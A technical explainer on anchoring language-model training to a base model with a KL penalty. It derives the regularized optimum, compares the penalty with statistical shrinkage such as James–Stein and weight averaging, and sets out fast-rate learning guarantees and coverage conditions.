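# Anchoring a trained model to its base: what it saves in data and which flaws it keeps

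## What does it mean to anchor a model to its base?

Anchoring is any penalty or constraint that keeps a language model close to its starting model during training. Developers use it mostly in the last part of training, when they tune the model on human feedback or scored tasks. The usual method is to subtract from the score an amount that grows as the model's responses become less typical of the starting model. Most implementations of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) still used such a penalty in 2026, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). The penalty makes training less sensitive to errors in a score learned from limited data, but it also partly preserves the starting model's flaws.

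### The stages of training

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. The probability of a whole passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and sampling one token after another produces new text.

Training begins with pretraining, in which the network learns to predict the next token across a very large and general body of text. This stage is by far the largest and gives the model most of its knowledge. The resulting model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. In Lambert's example, a model given a question about the capital of France continues with the same question about Germany and Italy.

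Supervised fine-tuning then continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of prompts paired with good responses. According to *Controllable AI* (2026), it adds little raw ability and mainly draws out and formats what the model can already do.

In the final stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a number called a reward, and training raises the probability of responses with high rewards. For some tasks an automatic check supplies the reward, such as a test that a computer program passes or fails. For open-ended tasks developers first build a reward model, a separate network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. They fit it to comparisons in which human raters see two responses to the same prompt and choose the better one. The standard Bradley–Terry model sets the probability that a rater prefers response A to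 response B at 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))), where r is the score. This probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the zero point of the score is therefore arbitrary for each prompt, and that scores for responses far from those people compared are extrapolations.

The amount of human data can be modest. OpenAI's InstructGPT, whose recipe became the standard around the release of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 examples for fine-tuning, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 prompts for reinforcement learning, according to Lambert. Later recipes have more stages and vary widely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) notes that developers who train on checkable tasks often skip preference tuning.

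In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the prompt x, the action is the complete response y, and the policy π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives y in reply to x. The penalty measures the trained model's distance from a fixed model called the reference policy, π_ref. Lambert reports that this is most often the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and sometimes an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning. Here "base model" also means the reference policy, although engineers often reserve the term for the network straight after pretraining.

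### KL divergence and the regularized objective

The standard measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For two probability distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log( P(y) / Q(y) ),

with the sum running over all possible responses y. It is the average, over samples drawn from P, of the logarithm of how much more probable the sample is under P than under Q. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The divergence is zero when P and Q are identical and positive otherwise, but it is not a true distance, because KL(P‖Q) and KL(Q‖P) generally differ.

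Anchoring usually relies on KL(π‖π_ref), the reverse KL, which is easy to estimate because it averages over the trained model's responses. You sample a response from the trained model, compute its log-probability under both models, and subtract. The reverse KL is large when the trained model often gives responses that the base rarely gives. Dropping common responses can increase it much less. A model that never gives half of the base's output (by probability) and keeps the rest in proportion has a reverse KL of only log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, while a model that always gives one response with a base probability of one in a million has a reverse KL of 13.8 nats.

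The regularized objective subtracts this divergence from the expected reward:

maximise E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation runs over responses from π, and the whole expression is averaged over prompts. The anchor strength β is a price in units of reward per nat. A larger β means a stronger anchor.

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues used this objective with a reward model learned from human comparisons. They took the KL constraint from earlier work by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. They wanted the penalty to keep responses varied and to hold the policy in the range where the reward model was valid. Outside that range, the learned score can keep rising while true quality falls, which is known as over-optimization. In some tasks the raters judged only style, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on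 topic. Runs with the same β sometimes ended at quite different distances from the base, so in some experiments the team adjusted β during training, by at most 2% per step, to hold the divergence near a target.

In all formulas here, β is the weight of the penalty, but notation varies between papers. Much of the theoretical work, including *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024), uses η for 1/β, so a large η means a weak anchor. Some papers use β for the inverse of the weight.

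### The regularized optimum

When the reward is known exactly, the objective has a solution in closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The policy π* is the regularized optimum. Its probability for each response is the base's probability, π_ref(y|x), multiplied by exp(r(x,y)/β), which grows exponentially with the reward, and divided by Z(x). Z(x) is the sum of these products over all responses, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one.

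The shortest proof, which follows a lemma in Zhang (2026), *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, begins by taking logarithms of the formula and solving for the reward:

r(x,y) = β log( π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

Substituting this into the objective cancels π_ref. For any policy π whatever,

E[r] − β KL(π‖π_ref) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The term β log Z(x) does not depend on π, and the divergence on the right is nonnegative and equals zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique maximizer. The identity also shows that any policy π falls short of the maximum regularized objective by exactly β KL(π‖π*). The results on fast learning rates start from this last fact.

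As β grows, the exponential factor approaches 1 for every response, so π* approaches the base. As β shrinks toward zero, π* concentrates on the highest-reward responses among those the base can produce. Any response with zero probability under the base also has zero probability under π*, because zero multiplied by any factor is zero. Neural networks rarely assign a probability of exactly zero, but they can give a long response a probability so small that training will in practice never sample it. Theorists use the word "coverage" for how much probability the reference policy gives to the responses a good policy would use.

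In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) read the formula as Bayes' rule. The base is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the evidence, and the regularized optimum is the posterior. Lowering β strengthens the evidence. Halving β has the same effect as observing the evidence twice. Reward training with a KL penalty then amounts to variational inference, a standard technique that here means looking for the closest approximation to the posterior among the distributions the network can represent.

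Korbak and colleagues use this reading to explain why the penalty is there. Without it, the best policy gives only the highest-scoring response (or responses, if several tie), so the model loses its variety even if the reward is perfect. They conclude that the penalty is part of what makes the goal sensible for a generative model, and that reinforcement learning is a poor description of the training. They concede that the Bayesian view offers little guidance on settings such as β.

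The equivalence is mathematically exact, but it does not make the base a good prior. A statistician's prior represents how plausible each hypothesis is before the data arrive, whereas a base model's probabilities reflect how often similar text occurred in its training data. The anchor carries useful information where common responses are also good, but the formula also counts common flaws as plausible.

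### A worked example

Suppose that on some prompt the base gives a good answer, with reward 1, 10% of the time and a flawed answer, with reward 0, 90% of the time. In the Bayesian form, the base's odds of a good answer are 1 to 9, and the reward multiplies them by e^(1/β). At β = 0.5 the factor is 7.4, which raises the odds to 0.82 to 1, so the trained model gives a good answer 45% of the time. At β = 0.2 the factor is 148, and it gives a good answer 94% of the time.

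| β | Good answers at the regularized optimum | Divergence from the base (nats) | Reward given up against the best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11% | 0.0005 | 0.89 |
| 1 | 23% | 0.07 | 0.77 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| 0.2 | 94% | 1.96 | 0.06 |
| 0.1 | 99.96% | 2.30 | 0.0004 |

The optimal policy at β = 0.5 still gives some flawed answers, so they would remain even with unlimited data and perfect training. A policy that always gave the good answer would earn a reward of 1, but it would sit log 10 ≈ 2.30 nats from the base, so its regularized score would be 1 − 1.15 = −0.15. That is lower than the score of the untouched base, which gets 0.10 despite being wrong nine times in ten. The regularized optimum scores 0.25.

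### Other forms of anchoring

Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges the closed-form formula to give the reward, then fits the policy directly to human comparisons. It needs no separate reward model but keeps β and the reference policy. A penalty on the distance between weights, such as the sum of squared parameter changes, limits how far the network moves but only indirectly limits how much its responses change. Early stopping ends training once the model has moved a set distance. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that in practice an explicit KL penalty often makes little difference compared with early stopping. Best-of-n sampling leaves the base unchanged, draws n responses and returns the highest-scoring one. In the examples of *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024), its trade-off between win rate and divergence is close to that of the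 regularized optimum.

The anchor can also move. Zhang's method measures divergence from whichever recent version of the model generated the training data. Each update therefore stays close to a recent policy, but over many updates the model can end up far from its starting point.

### Estimation error and regularization bias

In practice nobody knows the reward exactly. Training produces some policy π̂ from a finite number of examples, n, and π̂ differs from the regularized optimum π*. Its total shortfall in reward against the best possible policy splits into two parts:

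best reward − reward of π̂ = (best reward − reward of π*) + (reward of π* − reward of π̂).

The gap between the best policy and π* is the regularization bias. It would remain even with unlimited data, and the last column of the table shows its size in the example. The gap between π* and π̂ is the estimation error, which more data can shrink. This split leaves out two other sources of loss. The optimizer may fail to reach the solution the data imply, and the reward may be wrong in ways that more examples of the same kind would not correct.

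A stronger anchor reduces the effect of estimation error because the policy depends on the reward only through r/β. If a learner overestimates the advantage of one response over another by 0.1, the odds between them are off by a factor of e^(0.1/β). At β = 0.5 that factor is 1.22, and at β = 0.01 it is about 22,000. With almost no anchor, a small error in the learned reward can determine which response the model gives.

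The bias grows as β increases. It can never exceed β log(1/p), where p is the base's probability of the best response, because a policy that always gave that response would incur a penalty of exactly this size, and the regularized optimum must score at least as well on the regularized objective. The limit is loose in the example, where it is 0.46 at β = 0.2 and the actual bias is 0.06, but it shows that the bias depends on the strength of the anchor and how rare the best response is under the base.

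Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, proves that under a sufficiently strong penalty the reference policy is already nearly optimal on the regularized objective, so learning needs no data. In the example at β = 10, the untrained base comes within 0.005 of the best regularized score but still gives a flawed answer 90% of the time. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) likewise warns that the choice of penalty changes the learning problem as well as its difficulty. A developer who wants to come close to the best unregularized policy must make β small, and Liu shows that the number of examples required then returns to what it would be without a penalty.

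Much of the theory measures success on the regularized objective. Zhao, Ye and colleagues, for example, compare the learned policy with π* rather than with the policy that earns the most reward. The estimation error in such results is β KL(π̂‖π*), which excludes the regularization bias, so a guarantee of this kind can be correct without showing much about how good the answers are. An anchor improves the answers only if it removes more estimation error than it adds bias, as in the shrinkage estimators that statisticians have studied since Charles Stein and Willard James.

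## Why can pulling an estimate toward a fixed point make it more accurate?

An estimator is a rule that turns data into a guess about an unknown quantity. Its bias is the gap between the truth and its average guess over many repetitions of the same experiment. Its variance is how widely the guesses scatter around that average. The mean squared error, or average squared distance from the truth, equals the variance plus the square of the bias. A slightly biased estimator can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one if its guesses scatter much less. Shrinkage moves each estimate part of the way toward a fixed point, the anchor, which reduces the scatter but can add bias.

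### The best weight for the anchor

Take an unknown number θ and n independent measurements of it, each with variance σ². Their average, the sample mean, is unbiased and has variance σ²/n. The anchor is a fixed number that misses θ by b. A combined estimate puts weight w on the anchor and 1 − w on the sample mean. Its variance is (1 − w)²σ²/n and its bias is wb, so

mean squared error = (1 − w)²σ²/n + w²b².

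The error is smallest where its derivative, −2(1 − w)σ²/n + 2wb², equals zero, which gives

best w = (σ²/n) / (σ²/n + b²).

The best weight on the anchor is larger when the data are noisier and smaller when the anchor is farther from the truth. For n independent measurements with noise variance σ² and an anchor at distance b from the truth, the mean squared error at that weight is 1/(n/σ² + 1/b²), compared with 1/(n/σ²) without an anchor. The anchor therefore reduces the error as much as σ²/b² additional measurements would, regardless of n.

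If each measurement has variance σ² = 1 and the anchor is b = 0.1 away from the true value, the anchor is as useful as 100 measurements. With n = 25 measurements, the sample mean has a mean squared error of 0.04. Putting the best weight, 0.8, on the anchor cuts this to 0.008, the same as for 125 measurements without an anchor.

| Measurements | Error with no anchor | Best weight | Error at the best weight | Error at a fixed weight of 0.8 |
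|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.80 | 0.0080 | 0.0080 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.50 | 0.0050 | 0.0068 |
| 150 | 0.0067 | 0.40 | 0.0040 | 0.0067 |
| 400 | 0.0025 | 0.20 | 0.0020 | 0.0065 |
| 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.04 | 0.00038 | 0.0064 |

A fixed weight of 0.8 stops helping at 150 measurements. At 2,500, it makes the error about 16 times as large as with no anchor, because the bias contributes 0.8² × 0.1² = 0.0064 at every sample size. In general, an anchor helps only if its weight is less than twice the best value. Above that, the borrowed information makes the result worse than the target's own data would alone, which is called negative transfer.

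Whether the anchor's weight falls as data accumulate depends on how the penalty enters the objective. If the estimate m minimises the sum of squared distances to the measurements plus λ(m − anchor)², the anchor's weight is λ/(n + λ). This shrinks as n grows, and λ = 100 is right for the example at every sample size. If m instead minimises the average squared distance plus the same penalty, the weight is λ/(1 + λ) however much data you have. The regularized objective for language models subtracts its penalty from an average reward, so with a fixed β, more data doesn't reduce the anchor's weight.

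### When the anchor's bias is unknown

The best weight depends on b², which is rarely known. *Combining Past Experimental Data for Efficient Estimation* (Zhang, Ham and Jasin, 2026) considers a firm that wants to use past experiments, which tested somewhat different changes, to make a new experiment's estimate more precise. If the firm knew the past experiment's bias b and variance V_s, and the new experiment's variance V, the best weight on the past result would be V/(V + V_s + b²), and the error would fall by V²/(V + V_s + b²). This reduction is positive for any finite bias, so even a poor source helps if its weight is small enough.

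The guarantee disappears when the firm has to estimate the bias. *Understanding the Risks and Rewards of Combining Unbiased and Possibly Biased Estimators* (Oberst, D'Amour and colleagues, 2022) points out that the natural estimate of the bias is the difference between the anchor and the sample mean, which contains all the noise of the sample mean. With normally distributed data and a single unknown number, no estimator beats the sample mean at every possible true value.

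A simple rule analysed by Oberst and colleagues can still limit the harm by replacing b² with the squared observed difference, d². With a fixed anchor and v = σ²/n, this rule moves the estimate by vd/(v + d²), which is at most √v/2, or half a standard error. The typical error can therefore grow by at most half, and the mean squared error by at most a factor of 2.25. If the anchor is extremely far off, the rule gives it almost no weight.

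Moderate biases cause the most trouble. In one simulation with 1,000 observations, the rule helped when the bias was no more than about two standard errors. Most of the rules that Oberst and colleagues compared did worst at three to five standard errors, where the bias is large enough to matter but still hard to detect.

### The James–Stein result

The situation changes with three or more unknown numbers. In 1956 Charles Stein proved that some other estimator then beats the separate sample means on total squared error, and in 1961 Willard James and Stein published a simple formula for one. Let X be a list of p independent, normally distributed estimates, each with variance σ², and let a be any fixed list of p anchor values. The James–Stein estimate is

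a + (1 − (p − 2)σ² / ‖X − a‖²)(X − a),

where ‖X − a‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the estimates and their anchors. For p ≥ 3, its expected total squared error is lower than that of X, whatever the true values and whatever the anchor. If the anchor is exactly right, the total falls from pσ² to 2σ². If the anchor is far off, the gain is tiny, but it never turns into a loss.

The formula works because many differences together show how accurate the anchor is. On average, ‖X − a‖² equals pσ², which comes from noise, plus the sum of the anchor's squared biases. A value well above pσ² indicates a poor anchor, so the formula gives the anchor less weight. A single number provides only one difference, which noise can easily dominate.

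The guarantee covers only the total error. As Oberst and colleagues note, shrinkage can be less accurate than the sample mean on any particular quantity. Suppose there are 100 quantities, each estimated with variance 1, and the anchor is exactly right on 99 of them but off by 10 on the last. ‖X − a‖² then averages 200, so the formula gives the anchor a weight of about 0.49 for every quantity. The total squared error falls from 100 to about 51, but the error on the last quantity rises from 1 to about 25, because its estimate is now roughly halfway between the truth and the anchor. The measurement of that quantity alone would have shown that the anchor was off by about ten standard errors.

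Similarly, if a base model is right on most prompts, an anchor strength that suits the average prompt will be too strong for the few where the base is badly wrong. The average score can improve even though the answers to those few prompts are worse than they would have been if the model had been trained on the same data without the anchor.

The guarantee also depends on how the errors are correlated. In *Adaptive Experimental Design Using Shrinkage Estimators*, Rosenman and Hunter (2026) study trials that compare several treatments with one control group, where the estimated effects are correlated because they share the control group's random error. For one standard extension of James–Stein, the guarantee requires the total variance to be more than twice the variance in the noisiest direction. If all groups have equal variances, this condition fails for any number of treatments when the groups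 are the same size, and holds only for five or more treatments when the control group is twice the size of each treatment group. Errors in a language model's answers also have common causes, because the same parameters produce every answer, so using many prompts does not by itself provide many independent comparisons.

### Learning the weight from the data

A Bayesian statistician would start from a prior, for example that the true values scatter around the anchor with variance τ². If each estimate has variance v, the best weight on the anchor is v/(v + τ²), which is the earlier formula with b² replaced by its average. *Prediction-Powered Adaptive Shrinkage Estimation* (Li and Ignatiadis, 2025) uses data from many parallel problems when τ² is unknown. Learning the weight from related problems is called empirical Bayes. The estimates scatter around the anchor with variance v + τ², so subtracting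 v from their observed variance around the anchor gives an estimate of τ².

Li and Ignatiadis use the predictions of a machine learning model as the anchor. Their method first uses a small set of labelled examples to correct the predictions within each problem. It then shrinks each corrected estimate toward the model's average prediction for that problem, by an amount that minimises an unbiased estimate of the total error. They prove that this choice of amount is optimal in the limit of many problems. Inaccurate predictions can still help if they correlate with the truth. In their simplified model, a reference value with correlation ρ to the truth removes a fraction ρ² of the prior variance, so a correlation of 0.9 removes 81%.

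Other recent work proves that adaptive shrinkage can be safe even when the source is biased. *Divide-and-shrink* (2026) splits the target estimate into two independent parts and shrinks each by an amount that depends on the data. The result is more accurate than the target-only estimate by the method's own error measure, however much the source population differs from the target. *Tuning-Free Covariance-Aware Sequential Shrinkage for Multi-Source Estimation* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives a range of shrinkage amounts that improve on the target-only estimate and chooses one by formula, without a separate validation set. Its guarantee covers a weighted sum of squared errors, so individual components of the estimate can still become less accurate.

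### More than one biased source

Adding sources does not necessarily help. If most sources are close to the target but a few are far away, their pooled average is biased, and a cautious rule will then give little weight to any of them. Jing and colleagues instead add sources one at a time, starting with the most promising. In their analysis of real data, this gave a mean squared error 37.6% lower than using the target data alone and 22.1% lower than the strongest competing method.

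A bias that all the sources share is harder to remove. Zhang and colleagues analyze their basic method as the number of past experiments grows without limit and the firm has to estimate every bias. The final estimate keeps the full bias if it is the same in every past experiment. Biases that vary widely can cancel, but the final estimate then includes the random error of the target data used to estimate them.

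Chakraborty and Maity (2026), in *The Statistical Cost of Adaptation in Multi-Source Transfer Learning*, measure how much error increases when the biases are unknown. They compare the best estimator that lacks this information with an oracle, a hypothetical estimator that is given a limit on the size of each bias. With one source, the oracle's advantage is at most a logarithmic factor. With two or more sources, and their number held fixed, the ratio of the best estimator's error to the oracle's grows like n/(d n₀) once this exceeds 1, where n is the number of examples from each source, n₀ the number from the target, and d the number of parameters. For a million examples per source, 100 from the target and 10 parameters, n/(d n₀) is 1,000.

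A rough calculation explains the formula. If two sources differ by about 1/√n₀, we cannot tell from the target data which one is right. Trusting the wrong one causes a squared error of about 1/n₀, while the oracle's error is about d/n. Ordinary anchoring has a single reference policy, so it corresponds to the easier case of one source. However, the result for that case assumes an estimator that adapts to the data, and a fixed β does not adapt.

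### Penalties centred on pretrained parameters

The choice of anchor also matters for neural networks. The traditional ridge penalty, also called weight decay, grows with the sum of the squared parameters, so it pulls them toward zero. Zero is an odd anchor in transfer learning, where a network trained on one task continues training on another, because the pretrained values already hold useful knowledge.

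In *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018) moved the centre of the penalty to the pretrained values. They called the method L2-SP, where SP stands for "starting point", and cited Stein's shrinkage as a precedent. They fine-tuned image-recognition networks that had been trained on large collections of object or scene images, using smaller tasks and choosing the strength of the penalty by cross-validation. Each accuracy below is an average over five runs.

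| Target task | Training images per class | Penalty toward zero | Penalty toward pretrained values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 80 | 79.6% | 84.2% |
| Dog breeds | 100 | 81.4% | 85.1% |
| Objects | 30 | 81.5% | 83.5% |
| Objects | 60 | 85.3% | 86.4% |

On the object task, doubling the number of images cut the gain from 2.0 to 1.1 percentage points, which fits the idea that an anchor matters less as data accumulate. The penalty toward the pretrained values also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning on indoor scenes, accuracy on the original scene task fell by 5.3 points with this penalty, compared with 24.1 points with the penalty toward zero. A variant that protected the parameters most important to the original task reduced forgetting slightly further but did not improve accuracy on the new tasks.

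Under simplifying assumptions, the trained parameters are a weighted average of the pretrained values and the values that fit the new data best, with a separate weight for each direction in parameter space. If the penalty has strength α and the training loss has curvature h in some direction, the pretrained value gets weight α/(h + α) in that direction. With α = 1, this weight is 10% where the curvature is 9 and 91% where it is 0.1. The new data therefore count for more in directions where they constrain the parameters strongly. Moving the parameters in a direction that affects only a few rare examples changes the average loss little, so the curvature there is low and the parameters stay close to their pretrained values.

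The penalty toward the pretrained values also helped when the source and target tasks were less alike, though accuracy was lower overall. The experiments came closest to negative transfer with variants that encourage parameters to stay exactly at their pretrained values. With a network pretrained on scenes, these variants did worse than the penalty toward zero on the object task with 60 images per class. Li and colleagues report that their optimizer handled these variants badly, so this is weak evidence that the source itself did harm.

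### Averaging a model with its base

Another way to anchor a network is to train it freely and then average its parameters with those of the base. A developer can try many averaging weights without retraining. Mitchell Wortsman and colleagues popularised this method for image models in 2021 under the name WiSE-FT.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) averaged the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions of several open language models. They measured accuracy and calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and how often it is right. The table shows results for Gemma 3 12B, a Google model with 12 billion parameters. The knowledge test is MMLU-Pro, the instruction test checks whether answers meet explicit requirements such as a minimum length, and a higher ToxiGen score means less toxic output.

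| Weight on the base | Knowledge test | Calibration error | Instruction following | ToxiGen safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 39.8% | 0.53 | 77.1% | 86.4 |
| 10% | 41.4% | 0.43 | 76.2% | 58.2 |
| 50% | 44.1% | 0.27 | 47.5% | 43.3 |
| 100% | 42.4% | 0.02 | 19.4% | 43.2 |

On the knowledge test, the equal blend beat both models it combined, much as a shrinkage estimate can beat both the sample mean and the anchor. Hu and colleagues interpret this geometrically but offer no formal theory of why it happens. The same blend lost much of the tuned model's ability to follow instructions, so no single weight was best for every purpose.

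The safety scores show how a good average can hide a flaw. Putting 10% of the weight on the base improved knowledge and calibration and barely changed instruction following, but removed about two-thirds of the safety gain from tuning. In Hu and colleagues' tests of Qwen 2.5 7B, an Alibaba model, every blend scored between 57.8 and 59.3 on ToxiGen, slightly below the base at 60.3 and far below the tuned model at 82.8. These results do not quite support their argument that a blend is at least as safe as the base model, which anyone can already download.

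Averaging does not always help either. *L20-Edu-135M* (2026) tried four blends of a very small language model and its fine-tuned version. The best blend had a mean score of 0.4150 across six tasks, against 0.4141 for the base and 0.4137 for the fine-tuned model, a difference the study calls too small to establish a general benefit. Hu and colleagues found that larger Gemma 3 models gained more accuracy on the knowledge test from averaging.

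### How closely a KL penalty resembles shrinkage

For log-probabilities, the resemblance is exact. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (2025) describes RLHF as multiplying the reference policy by exp(r/β), which adds r/β to the base's log-probabilities. Apart from normalisation, the log-probabilities of the regularized optimum are therefore a weighted average of those of the base and those of the optimum under a weaker anchor. Doubling β puts half the weight on the base. In the earlier example, where the base gives a good answer 10% of the time, the log-odds of a good answer are −2.2 under the base and 7.8 at β = 0.1. At β = 0.2 they are 2.8, halfway between the two.

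The formula for the sample mean is a special case. Suppose the responses are numbers, the reference policy is a normal distribution centred on the anchor with variance b², and the reward for y is −(y − x̄)²/2, where x̄ is the sample mean. The regularized optimum is then also a normal distribution, and its mean puts a weight of β/(β + b²) on the anchor. This equals the best weight when β = σ²/n, so in this case the right anchor strength is proportional to 1/n.

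The comparison is less exact for answer quality. In the example, going halfway back to the base in log-odds leaves 94% of answers good, whereas the average of the two percentages would be 55%. The effect of an anchor on quality therefore depends on where the model starts and how large the reward differences are. The comparison is even less exact for penalties on parameters and averages of parameters, because a small change in parameters can cause a large change in behaviour, as the ToxiGen scores show.

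The James–Stein guarantee does not apply here either. It assumes independent normal errors of known variance, concerns squared error, and requires a weight that depends on the observed distance from the anchor. Training with a fixed β meets none of these conditions in general. Shrinkage theory also usually assumes that the target data are unbiased, but a reward model can be systematically wrong.

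In the sample-mean example, a well-weighted anchor adds the equivalent of a fixed number of measurements, but the squared error falls roughly as 1/n with or without it. The theory of KL-regularized learning instead concerns whether the anchor changes the rate at which error falls.

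## Does anchoring reduce the number of examples needed?

With a KL penalty of fixed strength β, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the regularized optimum can grow as 1/(βε) instead of 1/ε². At β = 0.1 and ε = 0.001, that is 100 times fewer examples, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. This reduction requires a penalty that is strong relative to ε and a base model that covers the responses a good policy would use, and it applies only to error on the regularized objective.

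### Slow and fast rates

A learning method has a slow rate if its error falls as 1/√n, where n is the number of examples, and a fast rate if it falls as 1/n. Cutting the error to a tenth takes 100 times as many examples at the slow rate and 10 times as many at the fast rate.

The slow rate comes from responses whose average rewards are nearly equal. If two responses differ in average reward by g, and each rating contains noise of about 1, it takes about 1/g² ratings to tell which is better. A learner with n ratings therefore cannot reliably rank two responses that differ by 1/√n. If it has to commit to one, it will often pick the worse one and lose 1/√n in average reward. A difference of about this size is the worst case, because larger differences are easy to detect and mistakes over smaller ones lose less reward.

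*Fast Rates in Statistical and Online Learning* (van Erven, Grünwald and colleagues, 2015) traces the distinction to a 1974 book by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. For classification, they gave a rate of 1/n when some available predictor makes no mistakes, and 1/√n otherwise. Later researchers found fast rates even without a perfect predictor. With squared error, for example, a learner can reach 1/n if the class of predictors contains all averages of its members.

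### The Bernstein and central conditions

Two general conditions explain many of these cases. Let ℓ_f(Z) be the loss of predictor f on a random example Z, and let f* be the predictor in the class with the lowest average loss. The Bernstein condition requires constants G > 0 and 0 < κ ≤ 1 such that, for every f in the class,

E[(ℓ_f(Z) − ℓ_f*(Z))²] ≤ G (E[ℓ_f(Z) − ℓ_f*(Z)])^κ.

In words, a predictor that is almost as good as f* on average must also have almost the same loss as f* on most individual examples, so the noise in comparing the two shrinks with the gap in their average loss. If κ = 1 and this gap is μ, the difference in losses has variance of at most Gμ, and its average over n examples has noise of about √(Gμ/n). This noise exceeds the gap only if μ is below about G/n, which gives the fast rate of 1/n. Smaller κ gives slower rates of n^(−1/(2−κ)), such as n^(−2/3) at κ = 1/2.

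The central condition requires a constant c > 0 such that, for every f in the class,

E[exp(c(ℓ_f*(Z) − ℓ_f(Z)))] ≤ 1.

In words, a competitor may beat f* by a large margin only rarely. It follows that the probability of f beating f* by a total of t or more, over any number of independent examples, is at most e^(−ct). More data therefore does not give a worse predictor more room to build up a large lead by luck. Van Erven and colleagues prove that for bounded losses the central condition is equivalent to the Bernstein condition with κ = 1. (They write η for c and β for κ, neither of which has anything to do with anchor strength.)

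Mehta and Williamson (2014), in *From Stochastic Mixability to Fast Rates*, give an explicit bound under the same inequality. Suppose a learner chooses the predictor with the lowest observed loss from N candidates whose losses lie between 0 and V. With probability at least 1 − δ, its average loss exceeds that of f* by at most

6 max(V, 1/c) (log(1/δ) + log N) / n.

For 1,000 candidates, V = c = 1 and 95% confidence, this is about 59/n.

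Both conditions depend on the data as well as on the loss and the class of predictors. In classification, a standard way to meet them is to assume low noise, meaning that few examples have labels with nearly even odds. Mehta and Williamson note that the conditions hold only if the best predictor is unique. Plain reward maximisation often lacks a unique solution, because if two responses tie for the highest reward, every mixture of them is optimal. If they nearly tie, very different policies are nearly optimal.

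### How a KL penalty supplies curvature

The KL penalty removes these ties because the regularized objective always has a unique optimum, π*. Any other policy π scores β KL(π‖π*) lower on this objective, and close to π* that gap grows with the square of the change in probabilities. The objective therefore curves downward around its peak whatever the rewards are, so no low-noise assumption is needed.

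Suppose a learner overestimates the reward of one response relative to another by δ. Without an anchor, if the overrated response is really worse by slightly less than δ, the learner always chooses it and loses almost δ in reward. With an anchor, the learner only shifts some probability toward it, and the loss on the regularized objective is at most δ²/(8β). At β = 0.1, an error of 0.02 causes a loss of at most 0.0005, and halving the error to 0.01 cuts the maximum loss to a quarter of that. The squared form helps only while δ is small relative to β, and when δ is above 8β, the limit is larger than δ.

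### From a linear bound to a quadratic one

Zhao and colleagues (2024) use this observation to prove a guarantee for learning from rated responses. Let J(π) be the regularized objective, r̂ the reward function fitted to the data, Δ = r̂ − r its error, and π̂ the optimal policy under r̂.

Earlier analyses used only the fact that π̂ scores at least as well as π* when r̂ supplies the rewards. The KL terms cancel, which leaves

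J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ E_π*[r − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r].

The right-hand side is linear in the reward error. Let C be the largest factor by which any policy can exceed the base's probability for a response. Each term is then at most C times the average absolute error on the base's responses, which is at most C times the square root of the mean squared error. The mean squared error of a well-fitted reward falls as 1/n, so the bound falls as C/√n and the learner needs about C²/ε² examples. The square root makes this rate slow, and the bound is no better than one for training without a penalty.

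The new argument keeps the squared error. Let the reward change gradually from the true one to the estimated one, as r + tΔ with t going from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the regularized optimum at each point. Its shortfall on the true objective is L(t) = β KL(π_t‖π*). Substituting the closed-form formula for π_t and differentiating gives

L′(t) = (t/β) Var_π_t(Δ),

where the variance is over responses drawn from π_t. The slope is zero at t = 0 because π* is the optimum, so a small change in the reward has no first-order effect on the shortfall. By the mean value theorem, some γ between 0 and 1 satisfies

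J(π*) − J(π̂) = (γ/β) Var_π_γ(Δ) ≤ (1/β) E_π_γ[Δ²],

with all terms averaged over prompts. This is Lemma 3.9 of Zhao and colleagues. The equality printed in the lemma leaves out the factor γ, which does appear in the proof, but γ is at most 1, so the bound holds either way. No square root is needed now. If the mean squared error falls as 1/n, so does the shortfall.

Because this formula uses a variance, an error shared by all responses to a prompt does no harm. This is useful for reward models trained on human comparisons, since their zero point is arbitrary for each prompt.

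### Why the speed-up needs coverage

The quadratic bound averages the squared error over responses from π_γ, which lies between π* and π̂. If the data come from the base, a small average error on the data does not guarantee a small error on the responses that π_γ is likely to produce. Coverage measures how well the data represent those responses.

One measure is the factor C above, which depends only on probabilities. If the base gives some response once in a million samples, C is at least a million. Zhao and colleagues mainly use a different measure, D², which takes account of what responses have in common. It is the smallest number such that, for any two candidate reward functions r₁ and r₂ and any response y that the base can give to a prompt x,

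[r₁(x,y) − r₂(x,y)]² ≤ D² E[(r₁ − r₂)²],

where the expectation is over prompts and the base's responses. If D² is small, two candidates that nearly agree on typical responses cannot disagree much on any response.

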